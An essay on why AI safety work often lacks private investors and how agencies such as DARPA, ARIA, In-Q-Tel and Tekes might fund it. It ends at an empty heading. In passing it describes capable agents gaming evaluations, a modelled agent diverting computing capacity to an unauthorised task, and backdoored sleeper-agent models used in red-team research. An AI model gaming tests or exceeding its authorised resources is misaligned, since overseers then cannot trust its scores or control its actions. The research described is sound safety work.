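# Public innovation agencies as funders of AI safety work with no commercial return

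## Why some AI safety work has no investor

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. AI companies fund a good deal of this work, and investors back start-ups that sell some of it. Other safety work helps many people a little but earns its producer almost nothing, so private investors have little reason to fund it. Innovation agencies, which are public bodies that pay for research or new technology to change what is possible, not to earn a return, might fund it instead. The best known, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has funded research for the US military since 1958. Several such agencies have run AI safety programmes since 2024.

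### Alignment and evaluation

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams seeking money from the programme of that name, describes a typical problem. A model may fail because its training objective did not capture what people wanted, or because something it learned in training no longer works in a new situation. DARPA wants researchers to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. The researchers must also supply tests that show whether a model behaves this way.

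Evaluation means testing an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and developing the methods for such tests. The same guide gives an example of an evaluation project. Today's benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, do not credibly predict how an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) will perform in real use. A capable agent may also learn to recognise a test and game it. The project is to build tests that change as they run and intervene in the agent's situation, so that a good score is evidence of what will happen after release. Neither project has an obvious customer, and DARPA says the programme's problems "lack immediate commercial payoff".

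### Why markets underpay for knowledge

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. Street lighting is the usual example. A published method for detecting when an AI model lies also qualifies, since a thousand laboratories can use it at once and its developers cannot charge them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea across borders. Research also produces many spillovers, which are benefits to people who did not help pay for it. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that this happens because firms struggle to secure full rights to their results and because each new idea can combine with many older ones.

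Two American economists turned these observations into an argument for public funding. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) concluded that a competitive economy spends less on basic research than is best for society. Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) extended the claim to invention in general and gave three reasons for it.

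Research is risky because nobody can predict its output from its inputs. Investors can pass on only part of that risk, since insurance against a failed project would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. The producer also keeps only part of the value. Arrow imagines tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. The finding helps everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, as well as the next inventor who tries chemically related metals, but no workable patent law would let the producer charge them all. Finally, knowledge costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. The price that spreads it most widely is therefore close to zero, and at that price the producer earns almost nothing.

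Knowledge is hard to sell even where the law protects it. Arrow points out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) adds that a would-be buyer may benefit even if the sale falls through, because knowing the general nature of a discovery can be useful in itself.

Arrow expected the shortfall in investment to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research. Much alignment theory is basic research in this sense. In his 1962 paper, Arrow proposed funding from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

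For AI in particular, the theory is better developed than the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large international group of experts, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms because many fall on third parties, and many are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research requires large spending up front and its results leak to competitors, so exploratory work is probably in short supply and public grants "remain essential".

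Formal models give more mixed results. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive all the value its spending creates, but the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that diverts computing capacity to a task nobody authorised. If this also harms other firms, the investors who paid for the capacity may not bear the whole cost. Both results depend on assumptions about how firms behave, and neither shows how large the shortfall in safety investment is.

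Nelson himself came to distrust the framework. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he calls it "at best incomplete" to explain one institution by saying that another works badly. A profile on the HET Website, an economics reference site, quotes a harsher verdict, that market failure is a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state". Nelson wanted economists to ask what each kind of institution does well. Universities and public laboratories, for example, suit basic research because their staff are used to publishing what they find. The objection matters here because a gap in the market shows only that investors will not pay, not that a particular agency would spend the money well.

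### What a venture fund needs

A venture capital fund raises money from pension funds, endowments and rich individuals, buys shares in young companies and pays its backers when it sells those shares, usually within about ten years. Its managers typically take a yearly fee of around 2 percent and a fifth of the profit. Most start-ups fail or barely return the money invested, so the fund's profit has to come from a few very large wins.

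Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and aims to turn its $100 million into $300 million. Ten companies return nothing, six return their $5 million, and three return $15 million each. That makes $75 million, so the last company has to return $225 million, or 45 times what the fund invested in it. If the fund owns 15 percent of that company when it sells, the company must be worth $1.5 billion. The managers cannot know which of the 20 it will be, so they back only companies that they think could grow that large.

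Suppose a team needs $5 million to develop a test that reliably shows whether an AI agent will abuse its access to a hospital's computers. The test would be worth $200 million to the public because of the accidents it prevents. Once the team publishes it, AI companies copy it, regulators adopt it and patients benefit without knowing it exists. The team can sell $2 million worth of software and advice, which is 1 percent of the public benefit. The investor therefore loses $3 million, even though society gets back 40 times what the work cost. Charging more would not solve the problem, because fewer laboratories would run the test and the public benefit would shrink.

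Size is a separate obstacle. Even if the team built a company worth the full $200 million, a fund that owned 15 percent would receive $30 million, or six times its stake. That is a good return by most standards, but the fund needs 45 times its stake from its winner. Some safety work could therefore support a modest business and still not attract venture capital.

The 1 percent is made up for the example, but real shares are also small. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared productivity growth with profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that innovators kept only a tiny part of the value of new technology. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of that research, puts the share at about 2.2 percent. At that rate the evaluation team would earn $4.4 million and still lose money.

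Nordhaus's figure, however, covers only profits above the normal return on an investment, and American firms kept innovating throughout those decades. Even a small share of a very large benefit can be a large profit. Private investors stay away when the share they can keep does not cover the cost and the risk, and for much safety work that share is close to nothing.

The forum essay *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers* argues that taking investors' money pushes safety organisations towards making AI more powerful, because investors will expect a return that alignment cannot provide.

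### What sells and what does not

Companies can sell security testing and monitoring software for AI because the buyer gets a benefit that its rivals do not. A bank that plans to use an AI model, for example, will pay specialists to try to break it first. In the online discussion *AI Safety Needs Startups*, one commenter says safety companies can offer products such as monitoring for sensitive industries and tools that catch "jailbreaks" (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) as they happen.

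Other work is useful mainly inside frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product, so the company can profit without selling the technique itself. Arrow noted that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg likewise treated basic research as a very long-term investment for firms able to plan that far ahead.

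Such companies do publish safety research, but unevenly. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what incentive the companies had to pursue each approach. They singled out three neglected areas:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault;
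- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact with one another;
- safety by design, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in a certain way.

The count is more than two years old, a long time in this field, so it is better evidence that gaps occur than of where they are now.

Some AI safety work has no buyer. A team that shows a promising method doesn't work may save other laboratories months of effort, but it has nothing to sell them. An open benchmark is useful because everyone can run it and compare scores, and charging for access would limit who could do so. Theory has the problem that Arrow saw in all basic research, which is that its funders can capture little of its value.

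Independent checks on powerful firms are even harder to fund. A company has little desire to pay for bad news about its own product, and an evaluator who depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from investigating or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Public funding does not guarantee these checks either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the small US government office that assesses new AI products had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

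Which safety work can be sold changes over time. In July 2025 the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project, which offered researchers grants and computing time and also promised private venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". Its organisers evidently expected part of the field to find customers. Laws can also create customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could lead insurers, or the AI companies themselves, to pay jointly for safety research. Markets can disappear too, for instance when a frontier company builds monitoring into its model at no charge and a start-up can no longer sell its own. A public funder may therefore start a programme that no investor would back at the time, but that could attract several investors three years later.

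### Who else could pay

Public funders, and bodies on similar lines, have tried several ways of paying for work that investors avoid.

- DARPA, its energy counterpart ARPA-E and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) use the ARPA model, in which a small agency hires temporary programme managers who design programmes, choose projects and may stop them early.
- In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor with money from US intelligence agencies, buys stakes in start-ups whose technology those agencies could use.
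- Tekes, the Finnish technology agency that is now part of Business Finland, shares the cost of research and development with companies through grants and loans.
- A focused research organisation is a non-profit laboratory, run like a start-up for a limited time, that builds one public good such as a tool or a dataset.

Additionality is the part of funded work that would not have happened, or would have happened later or on a smaller scale, without public money. If an agency spends $5 million on a test that a frontier company would have built for itself next year, the public gains a year and perhaps a published version, which may be worth much less than $5 million. Economists and think tanks have also long argued over whether public funding crowds out private investment. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) disputes the Heritage Foundation's charge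 that government technology programmes do this, arguing that public research makes private research more productive. Both effects can occur, and for AI safety the balance should depend on the type of work. Crowding out is a real risk in security testing, which customers already pay for, but is unlikely for work on negative results.

Capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public. Capture is a risk in AI safety because frontier companies have the best models, much of the computing power and many of the experts. An agency that needs their help may gradually favour problems the companies want solved over tests they would rather avoid.

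Arrow did not assume that public funders would do well. Once a government pays for research, someone has to decide how much to spend and how to keep the spending efficient, with no market price as a guide. Arrow cited a RAND Corporation colleague, Charles Hitch, who thought that governments shied away from risky projects and centralised too much. People who accept the whole argument for public money can therefore still disagree about these agencies, and they do so on questions that the agencies' records can help to answer:

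- How much of the work would companies, charities or ordinary research grants have paid for anyway?
- Does a programme manager with wide discretion choose better projects than a panel of reviewers?
- How many projects fail, and does the agency stop the failing ones in time?
- Will the money last until someone else takes over the result and maintains it?
- Can an agency pay for unwelcome findings about companies whose cooperation it needs?

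## The case for agencies run by programme managers: DARPA, ARPA-E and ARIA

Charles Hitch complained that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much, a criticism Arrow repeated. Supporters of the ARPA model think it avoids both problems, because a programme manager can back ideas that a committee would find too strange and move the money when a project disappoints.

### How a programme runs

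DARPA and ARPA-E, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, recruit programme managers from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that this turnover brings in new ideas and that the post helps the managers' later careers. Managers told the committee behind the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) that they joined partly because they could support about 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest technology or venture capital firm. They also said the short term pushed them to find promising ideas quickly.

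A new manager looks for what ARPA-E calls "white space", which can be an idea few people have explored or a gap other funders have left. Managers visit laboratories, hold workshops and ask industry what is holding it back. At DARPA they also ask the military what it needs.

An ARPA-E manager can spend up to 18 months of a three-year term turning the gap into a programme, so most managers create only one. Colleagues look for flaws in the plan before the agency's leaders approve it, and several former managers told the National Academies' committee that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. The finished programme usually has a numerical target. For example, ARPA-E's 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid accepted only ideas that could plausibly reach $100 per kilowatt-hour, a figure the industry later adopted as a benchmark.

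The agency then publishes a call for proposals. Applicants to ARPA-E usually start with a short concept paper, which saves weak candidates the work of a full application. ARPA-E's first call, in 2009, drew 3,700 concept papers. The agency encouraged 334 full applications and chose 37 projects, according to the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*. DARPA also invites a brief summary first in its *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a standing call for ideas.

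ARPA-E's managers read outside reviews of proposals but do not have to follow the scores, and DARPA's managers can choose projects without outside review. Programme managers also put teams together. Robert Taylor ran the DARPA programme that built ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He gave the work to an assembled group of contractors instead of Raytheon, a large defence company, because he thought the group was a better "cultural fit".

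Each team agrees technical milestones with the manager and reports every quarter. The manager can then extend a deadline, enlarge a budget, change the goal or recommend termination. Most public funders leave researchers alone once they have the money, and some evidence supports that approach too. Azoulay and two other economists found in 2011 that biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute left free to change direction published more high-impact papers than similar scientists with fixed government grants. But Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model moves the freedom to explore from the researcher to the manager. Its results therefore depend heavily on whom the agency hires.

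The last step is transition. DARPA looks for a military service or contractor to take over the result, while ARPA-E gives every project an adviser who helps the team plan a route to market.

### Money, legal freedom and customers

In 2018, DARPA had an annual budget of about $3 billion and roughly 100 programme managers. ARPA-E is far smaller. Congress gave it $306 million in 2017, although the experts who proposed it wanted its budget to reach $1 billion a year. The Department of Energy (2025) planned up to four new focused ARPA-E calls for proposals for fiscal year 2026. The British government initially promised ARIA £800 million for its first several years.

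All three agencies are exempt from some ordinary government rules. Congress allowed ARPA-E to hire up to 120 technical staff outside the civil service laws and had its director report directly to the energy secretary. DARPA has similar hiring powers, and both agencies can use "other transaction authority" to sign non-standard contracts. DARPA's managers can use it to give a team millions of dollars very quickly. Parliament exempted ARIA from normal procurement rules in 2022, left it outside freedom of information law and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

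The agencies differ most in who would use their results. DARPA works for the armed forces, which can buy what it develops. ARPA-E has to persuade private energy companies to adopt its technologies, and ARIA has no government department ready to use its inventions. Each ARIA programme starts from what one person thinks is missing. The news article *British DARPA to build AI gatekeepers for quantitative safety guarantees* describes ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme as the brainchild of its programme director, David Dalrymple.

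### What the National Academies found essential

After studying ARPA-E's operations, the National Academies singled out three features:

- a director with the technical and leadership skill to keep staff confident and independent;
- programme managers with real authority over programmes and projects;
- active management of projects after the award.

The committee cautioned that an agency might succeed without these features or fail with them. It drew on interviews and ARPA-E's own records, including those of 234 completed projects. Many projects changed manager partway through, and on average this did not harm them. That finding matters for a model built on short appointments, although the records covered only the agency's first six years.

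Two earlier US bodies with less independence than DARPA offer a rough comparison. The Department of Energy ran a small office for high-risk ideas from 1977 to 2000, but kept it under ordinary hiring rules and inside the department's hierarchy. The office never produced the transformation its founders wanted. In 2002 Congress created HSARPA within the Department of Homeland Security, with a mandate modelled on DARPA's. The department kept control of HSARPA's decisions and for most of its life steered it towards conventional projects. Both bodies also had small budgets. HSARPA had $38 million in 2007, when DARPA had $3.1 billion. The effect of independence therefore can't be separated from the effect of money in their records.

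Azoulay and colleagues think that the ARPA practices work best as a set. For instance, a manager who chooses risky projects needs the power to stop them. Azoulay and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this idea on research programmes. Their paper is also not independent of the National Academies' assessment, because Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee and their two co-authors analysed data for it. Officials elsewhere in the department disagreed about the model's value. The renewable energy office copied several ARPA-E practices, including agreements that it could terminate, but a representative of the fossil energy office said that none of them should spread to the rest of the department.

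### Whether AI safety suits the model

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the ARPA model only when the field has a clear mission, the technology is young and has plenty of room to improve, and the innovation system is inefficient, meaning that good ideas often fail to reach the people who could use them.

A mission in this sense needs measurable goals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the US government's BRAIN Initiative is a poor fit because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the human brain. "Make AI safe" has the same defect, but goals for evaluation work are easier to measure. A manager could ask for a test that finds 95 percent of the backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) that a rival team has planted, with few false alarms. Parts of alignment qualify too. In its AI Forge guide, DARPA asks for models that stop and consult a person when the stakes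 are high, and researchers can count how often a model does so. Theory about how a far more capable system might come to share human aims has no such measure, and Azoulay and colleagues consider the ARPA model unsuitable for basic research. Numerical targets are also particularly risky here because a capable system may game the test.

Azoulay and colleagues explain what they mean by a young technology with the S-curve, a graph of a technology's performance against the effort spent on it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the ideas run out. ARPA money belongs near the bottom of the curve, where something already works but few people have tried to improve it. Tests for AI agents appear to be at that stage. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that researchers do not agree on which directions are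 most likely to make AI secure and reliable. Training models to follow instructions is much further along, and frontier companies already work on it for their own reasons. Some alignment theory is too early for ARPA money because there is no working technology yet to improve.

Drug development is an example of an efficient innovation system. A start-up takes a new drug through early trials, then a larger company buys the start-up and finishes the work. A new energy technology has no such route, because it needs expensive demonstrations and must compete with established suppliers from its first day on sale. AI safety looks more like energy. IFP argues that the best security researchers are spread too thinly for every frontier company to build its own tools, and that non-profit groups are too small to build them for the companies. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, told the White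 House that some AI research would remain underfunded under commercial incentives alone, although US firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. Both organisations were arguing for public money, and neither measured the funding shortfall.

Evaluation therefore meets the conditions fairly well. Alignment work with a testable result meets most of them, and alignment theory would be better funded through ordinary research grants.

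### HACMS, the nearest precedent

DARPA has already used this method to fund work on a kind of safety that manufacturers were not supplying. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tried to make vehicles that hackers could not take over. The researchers used formal methods, which include mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. A proof can cover every possible input as long as its assumptions hold, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them.

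*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the managers' account. Security researchers had already broken into cars through Bluetooth, the built-in phone connection and a doctored song on a CD. DARPA gave its teams pairs of vehicles, one that every researcher could study and one with restricted access. The aircraft team had a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA also hired professional hackers as a "red team" and gave them six weeks with the documents and source code. The red team took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator.

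The programme then ran in three phases of 18 months, each ending with another attack. In the first, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the aircraft would ignore any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender. The red team had another six weeks and could not break in.

The next phase addressed a more realistic case, since few owners can afford to replace all the software in a vehicle. The team installed seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, and used it to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into sealed partitions, including one for the critical code and another for unverified camera software. The red team received full administrator control of the camera partition and destroyed the camera software, but could not get out of the partition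 or disturb the flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers also failed against the Little Bird while it was flying with two test pilots on board. DARPA later invited anyone to attack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacking convention, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that no one succeeded.

All this was cheap by military standards. Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests* puts the aircraft team's project at US$18 million over four and a half years. However, an Australian laboratory had already built seL4, spending two person-years on the design and code, 11 on the proof and nine on better tools. Fisher and colleagues say that seL4 and a French compiler with a similar proof were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme. HACMS then showed that a technique that had worked on a small scale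 could protect a real aircraft. Azoulay and colleagues think an ARPA is most useful at this stage of a technology's development.

Adoption was slower. In the final phase the researchers studied how the tools might help military robots, ships' control systems and satellites. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress told the Pentagon to study the tools, and DARPA went on to apply them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Yet in 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, the agency was still paying to spread the method. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes two-year projects whose cost the agency shares with the armed services, and calls for "urgent, broad adoption". The Air Force was retrofitting its MQ-9 Reaper drone as one demonstration, according to the Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity*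 (2025). The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a newer programme that aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

HACMS is a better precedent for running a programme than for solving alignment. Its engineers could specify what the quadcopter must never do, but nobody can yet write a comparable specification for "do what the user intends", and a language model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code. The partitions are easier to copy, because engineers could surround an AI system they do not trust with verified software, much as HACMS confined the camera.

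### The missing customer

If DARPA struggled to spread its tools within the military, an agency without a military buyer might do worse. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that DARPA's success depended on having the military as its "single customer". By that argument, an ARPA for AI safety would fund good prototypes that nobody adopted. ARPA-E's experience gives this objection some support. The National Academies advised the agency to rethink its help with reaching the market, partly because companies that already knew how to sell products gained little from that help.

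Azoulay and colleagues disagree with Mowery. They point out that the military now buys only a small share of the world's computers and chips, and that DARPA has had to find other ways of influencing those technologies. They conclude that a clear mission matters more than a captive buyer. This answers Mowery only in part, because a mission helps a manager decide what to fund but does not make anyone use the result.

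The armed forces might still be a customer for some safety work. *AICRAFT*, an online discussion about a DARPA-funded alignment project, includes the argument that the Department of War has the budget to solve alignment and an incentive to do so, because it cannot use systems that pursue hidden goals. That is plausible for work on reliability and security, but the armed forces have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a chatbot manipulates teenagers.

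Government evaluators need such tests. CAISI, the US centre for AI standards, is working with DARPA and the NSF, the main American funder of basic science, on AI Forge. In separate recommendations on automated AI research, IFP asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026, which made it an uncertain customer for the tests, but Britain's AI Security Institute could be a customer for ARIA.

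Frontier AI companies are the other likely users, and there are few of them. A new battery has to reach mass production before it does much good, but a published safety test is useful as soon as a handful of companies run it. They have good reason to adopt a free tool if it improves their products, but less if it could delay a release, unless a law or an insurer requires it. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues expect full proofs of software to remain too expensive for some industries without pressure from regulation, liability or insurance.

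The objection is therefore weakest for evaluation tools that a public body already wants, and strongest for methods that only frontier companies could use and that would slow them down.

### Proposed budgets and Jones's estimate

IFP's proposal for an AI Security Office is the most detailed plan of this kind. The office would begin with a $250 million pilot, less than ARPA-E received in 2017, aimed at "sleeper agents", meaning models with backdoors. A deputy director from DARPA would choose the research teams, some to attack models and others to defend them. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, spend about 80 percent of its money outside the office and use the same flexible contracts as DARPA. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing several billion dollars.

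The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* calls for "several billion dollars" at once. The government would train very large models with no obvious commercial value, to learn about dangerous abilities years before companies found it profitable to build models that have them. This would be a single large project, whereas the ARPA model funds several competing ones. The Federation of American Scientists would prefer the government to work through existing bodies, including DARPA, and wants it to make AI security and assurance an official research priority.

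These sums reflect what a project might cost, not what safety is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to estimate the latter. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines a person who cares nothing for future generations and must decide how much income to give up to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The best share to spend, s, satisfies this equation:

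s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by what that person consumes in a year, and η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times yearly consumption per person, so V is about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so it is worth spending about 1.8 percent of national income each year.

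Jones's full model starts from a 1 percent risk over the next decade. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's national income would remove half of that removable part. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Because these numbers are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. For the United States, 1 percent is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). By comparison, CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts all federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

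In a third of the simulations, though, the best budget was zero. With Jones's starting values, the first dollar of spending brings about three dollars of benefit. If spending were one-fifth as effective, that dollar would bring only about 60 cents, and spending nothing would be better. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is, so Jones assumed a wide range. His model also covers every way of reducing the risk, not just research, and it gives no reason to prefer a public agency to a company or a university.

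Supporters of the ARPA model can still use the result to argue that, if the right budget could be enormous or zero depending on what works, it is worth spending a few hundred million dollars to find out. A three-year project can show whether a safety test catches dangerous behaviour, but not how much using the test would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

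## The case for the state as investor or co-funder: In-Q-Tel and Business Finland

DARPA usually pays for a technology first and looks for a user afterwards. In-Q-Tel and Business Finland want to see a likely customer before they pay, and they expect companies or other investors to cover part of the cost.

Supporters of this approach think the state should help firms turn safety into something they can sell. It can buy shares in a start-up, pay part of a research bill or become a product's first customer. The public then pays for only a fraction of the work. In-Q-Tel has said that commercial funds usually add about $40 for every dollar it invests (Erik German, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, Fortune, 2025). That figure does not show how much of the $40 would have been invested without In-Q-Tel.

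A company with paying customers also has a reason to maintain its product after public funding ends, the stage at which HACMS ran into difficulty. In his 2026 talk *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, In-Q-Tel's Lewis Rubinson treats strong commercial sales as a sign that a technology will keep improving.

### How In-Q-Tel works

In the late 1990s commercial firms led in information technology, and the CIA felt it was falling behind. *In-Q-Tel* (Yannuzzi, 2000), written by a member of the CIA team that designed a remedy, describes how the team spent four months testing its proposal on investors, executives and congressional staff. In February 1999 Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel as an independent non-profit company with a first-year budget of about $28 million. It worked for the CIA under a five-year charter and a yearly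 funding contract, but did not need the agency's approval for individual deals.

An office inside the CIA, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, turned the agency's needs into an unclassified list of problems. The first list included information security, safe use of the internet and ways to connect incompatible computer systems. In-Q-Tel would invest mainly where the CIA's needs overlapped with the interests of private firms. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, a separate CIA technology office handled the problems outside that overlap. So from the start, In-Q-Tel's founders left research with no commercial use to others.

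In-Q-Tel now works with more than a dozen US government bodies and had made over 850 investments by April 2026. It looks at about 1,000 companies a year. Junior staff search the trade press and telephone promising firms, so In-Q-Tel does not depend on unsolicited business plans. Specialists then examine each candidate's technology, finances and security. In 2004 the head of one company told a researcher that "a bunch of PhDs" had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions that no commercial customer had asked.

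In-Q-Tel offers a company that passes one of two deals. The first is a technology development agreement, which In-Q-Tel says is typically worth $500,000 to $3 million, although Rubinson's more recent figure is up to $5 million. The company uses the money to adapt its product to the needs of national security agencies. The second is a share purchase of $250,000 to $500,000, which gives In-Q-Tel an early view of a technology that might be useful later. Both deals give In-Q-Tel a small stake and the right to observe board meetings, but not control.

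The agencies also give the companies advice that would be hard to buy. German describes a start-up, Altaeros, whose communications blimp tore apart during a demonstration. The government customer suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's own suppliers, and the next version worked.

Under the original charter, either the company or In-Q-Tel owns any invention, and the US government gets a permanent free licence to use it for government purposes. The licence does not give anyone else access, so a company could use public money to develop a better safety test for AI agents and then keep the method secret from other laboratories.

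In-Q-Tel has no shareholders, so it keeps the gains from its stakes for its own work, according to slides published by the National Academies. Its founders hoped this income would gradually reduce its need for CIA money. By 2025 it had roughly $1 billion in assets but still received around $100 million a year from taxpayers.

In-Q-Tel's managers judge themselves by "pilots and adoptions", meaning how many products government users try and then keep. They want each company to have customers outside government, but that market can be small. In-Q-Tel's chief of staff told German that a company unlikely even to double its investors' money would be acceptable if the government got a useful product. In-Q-Tel can therefore back businesses that a venture fund would reject as too small, but it does not help projects that have nothing to sell.

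### What In-Q-Tel has bought in AI

Several of In-Q-Tel's investments concern AI testing, monitoring or security:

- Fiddler AI, announced in May 2021, makes software that explains an AI model's decisions and monitors its performance. An In-Q-Tel partner told ExecutiveBiz that it would help government agencies "better manage and monitor" their AI.
- Dreadnode raised $14 million in early 2025 from a group that included In-Q-Tel. SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems* describes one product that puts AI agents through simulated cyberattacks and another that attacks AI systems already in use to find their weaknesses.
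- GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes, was among the investments that The Washington Times (2025) reported in April 2025.
- Armadin, which simulates attacks on company networks, raised money from In-Q-Tel and several large venture funds in March 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- RevEng.AI checks finished software for hidden malicious functions. The NATO Innovation Fund (2026) led its $15 million funding round in May 2026, and In-Q-Tel took part.

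Fiddler and Dreadnode come closest to what this field means by evaluation. The other three mainly protect organisations against hackers and forgeries. All five sell something that a bank or a ministry would want for its own protection.

Private investors already fund this kind of business. SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025) reports that two large private venture firms backed a start-up that tests AI applications. Paladin Capital Group, an early investor in the AI security company CalypsoAI, says the technology firm F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. In-Q-Tel's most valuable contribution here is probably its link to government users, since other investors could have supplied the money.

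In slides from 2023, In-Q-Tel staff also shared lessons from auditing AI tools, including advice to judge a model by the harm it could do in real use as well as by its accuracy. This advice is a public good, but it came from staff work rather than an investment.

### How Tekes scored projects

Finland created Tekes in 1983 to share the cost of companies' research, and made it part of a larger agency, Business Finland, in 2018. Tekes aimed to renew Finnish industry, raise productivity and increase exports. It spent about €600 million in 2012.

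In *Welfare Effects of R&D Support Policies* (2024), Takalo, Tanayama and Toivanen explain how Tekes chose company projects between 2000 and 2008. One of the three economists spent 11 months at the agency to learn how it made decisions. A team of Tekes experts graded each application on several criteria. The two that mattered most were technological challenge, graded from 0 (none) to 5 (international state of the art), and commercial risk, graded from 0 (no identifiable risk) to 5 ("unbearable risk").

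The experts then made a proposal to a committee, which decided what share of the costs Tekes would pay. The limit was 50, 60 or 70 percent, depending largely on the firm's size. Successful applicants received 35 percent on average, and their projects cost an average of €483,000 over up to three years. Tekes paid against receipts, which made it harder for firms to spend the money on something else.

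Takalo and colleagues also wrote an equation for what such an agency is trying to achieve. In simplified form, the value of a project to the agency is:

(v − g × s) × R + profits

R is the amount spent on research and s is the share the state pays. Each euro of research benefits other people by v. Raising a euro of public money costs society g, which is more than one euro because taxes have side effects. The last term is the expected profit of the firm and its investors, including the subsidy. A project can therefore earn its backers little and still deserve support if v is large.

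However, a national agency has a reason to count only part of v. Takalo and colleagues argue that much of the benefit from Finnish research probably flows abroad, and that a Finnish agency should ignore that part. Similarly, when people worried in 2005 about foreign buyers taking over companies that Tekes had supported, a Tekes technology director said the agency's goal was for the economic benefits to "remain in Finland".

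The later question of how much extra research Tekes's money produced is separate from how it chose projects.

### Business Finland's present rules

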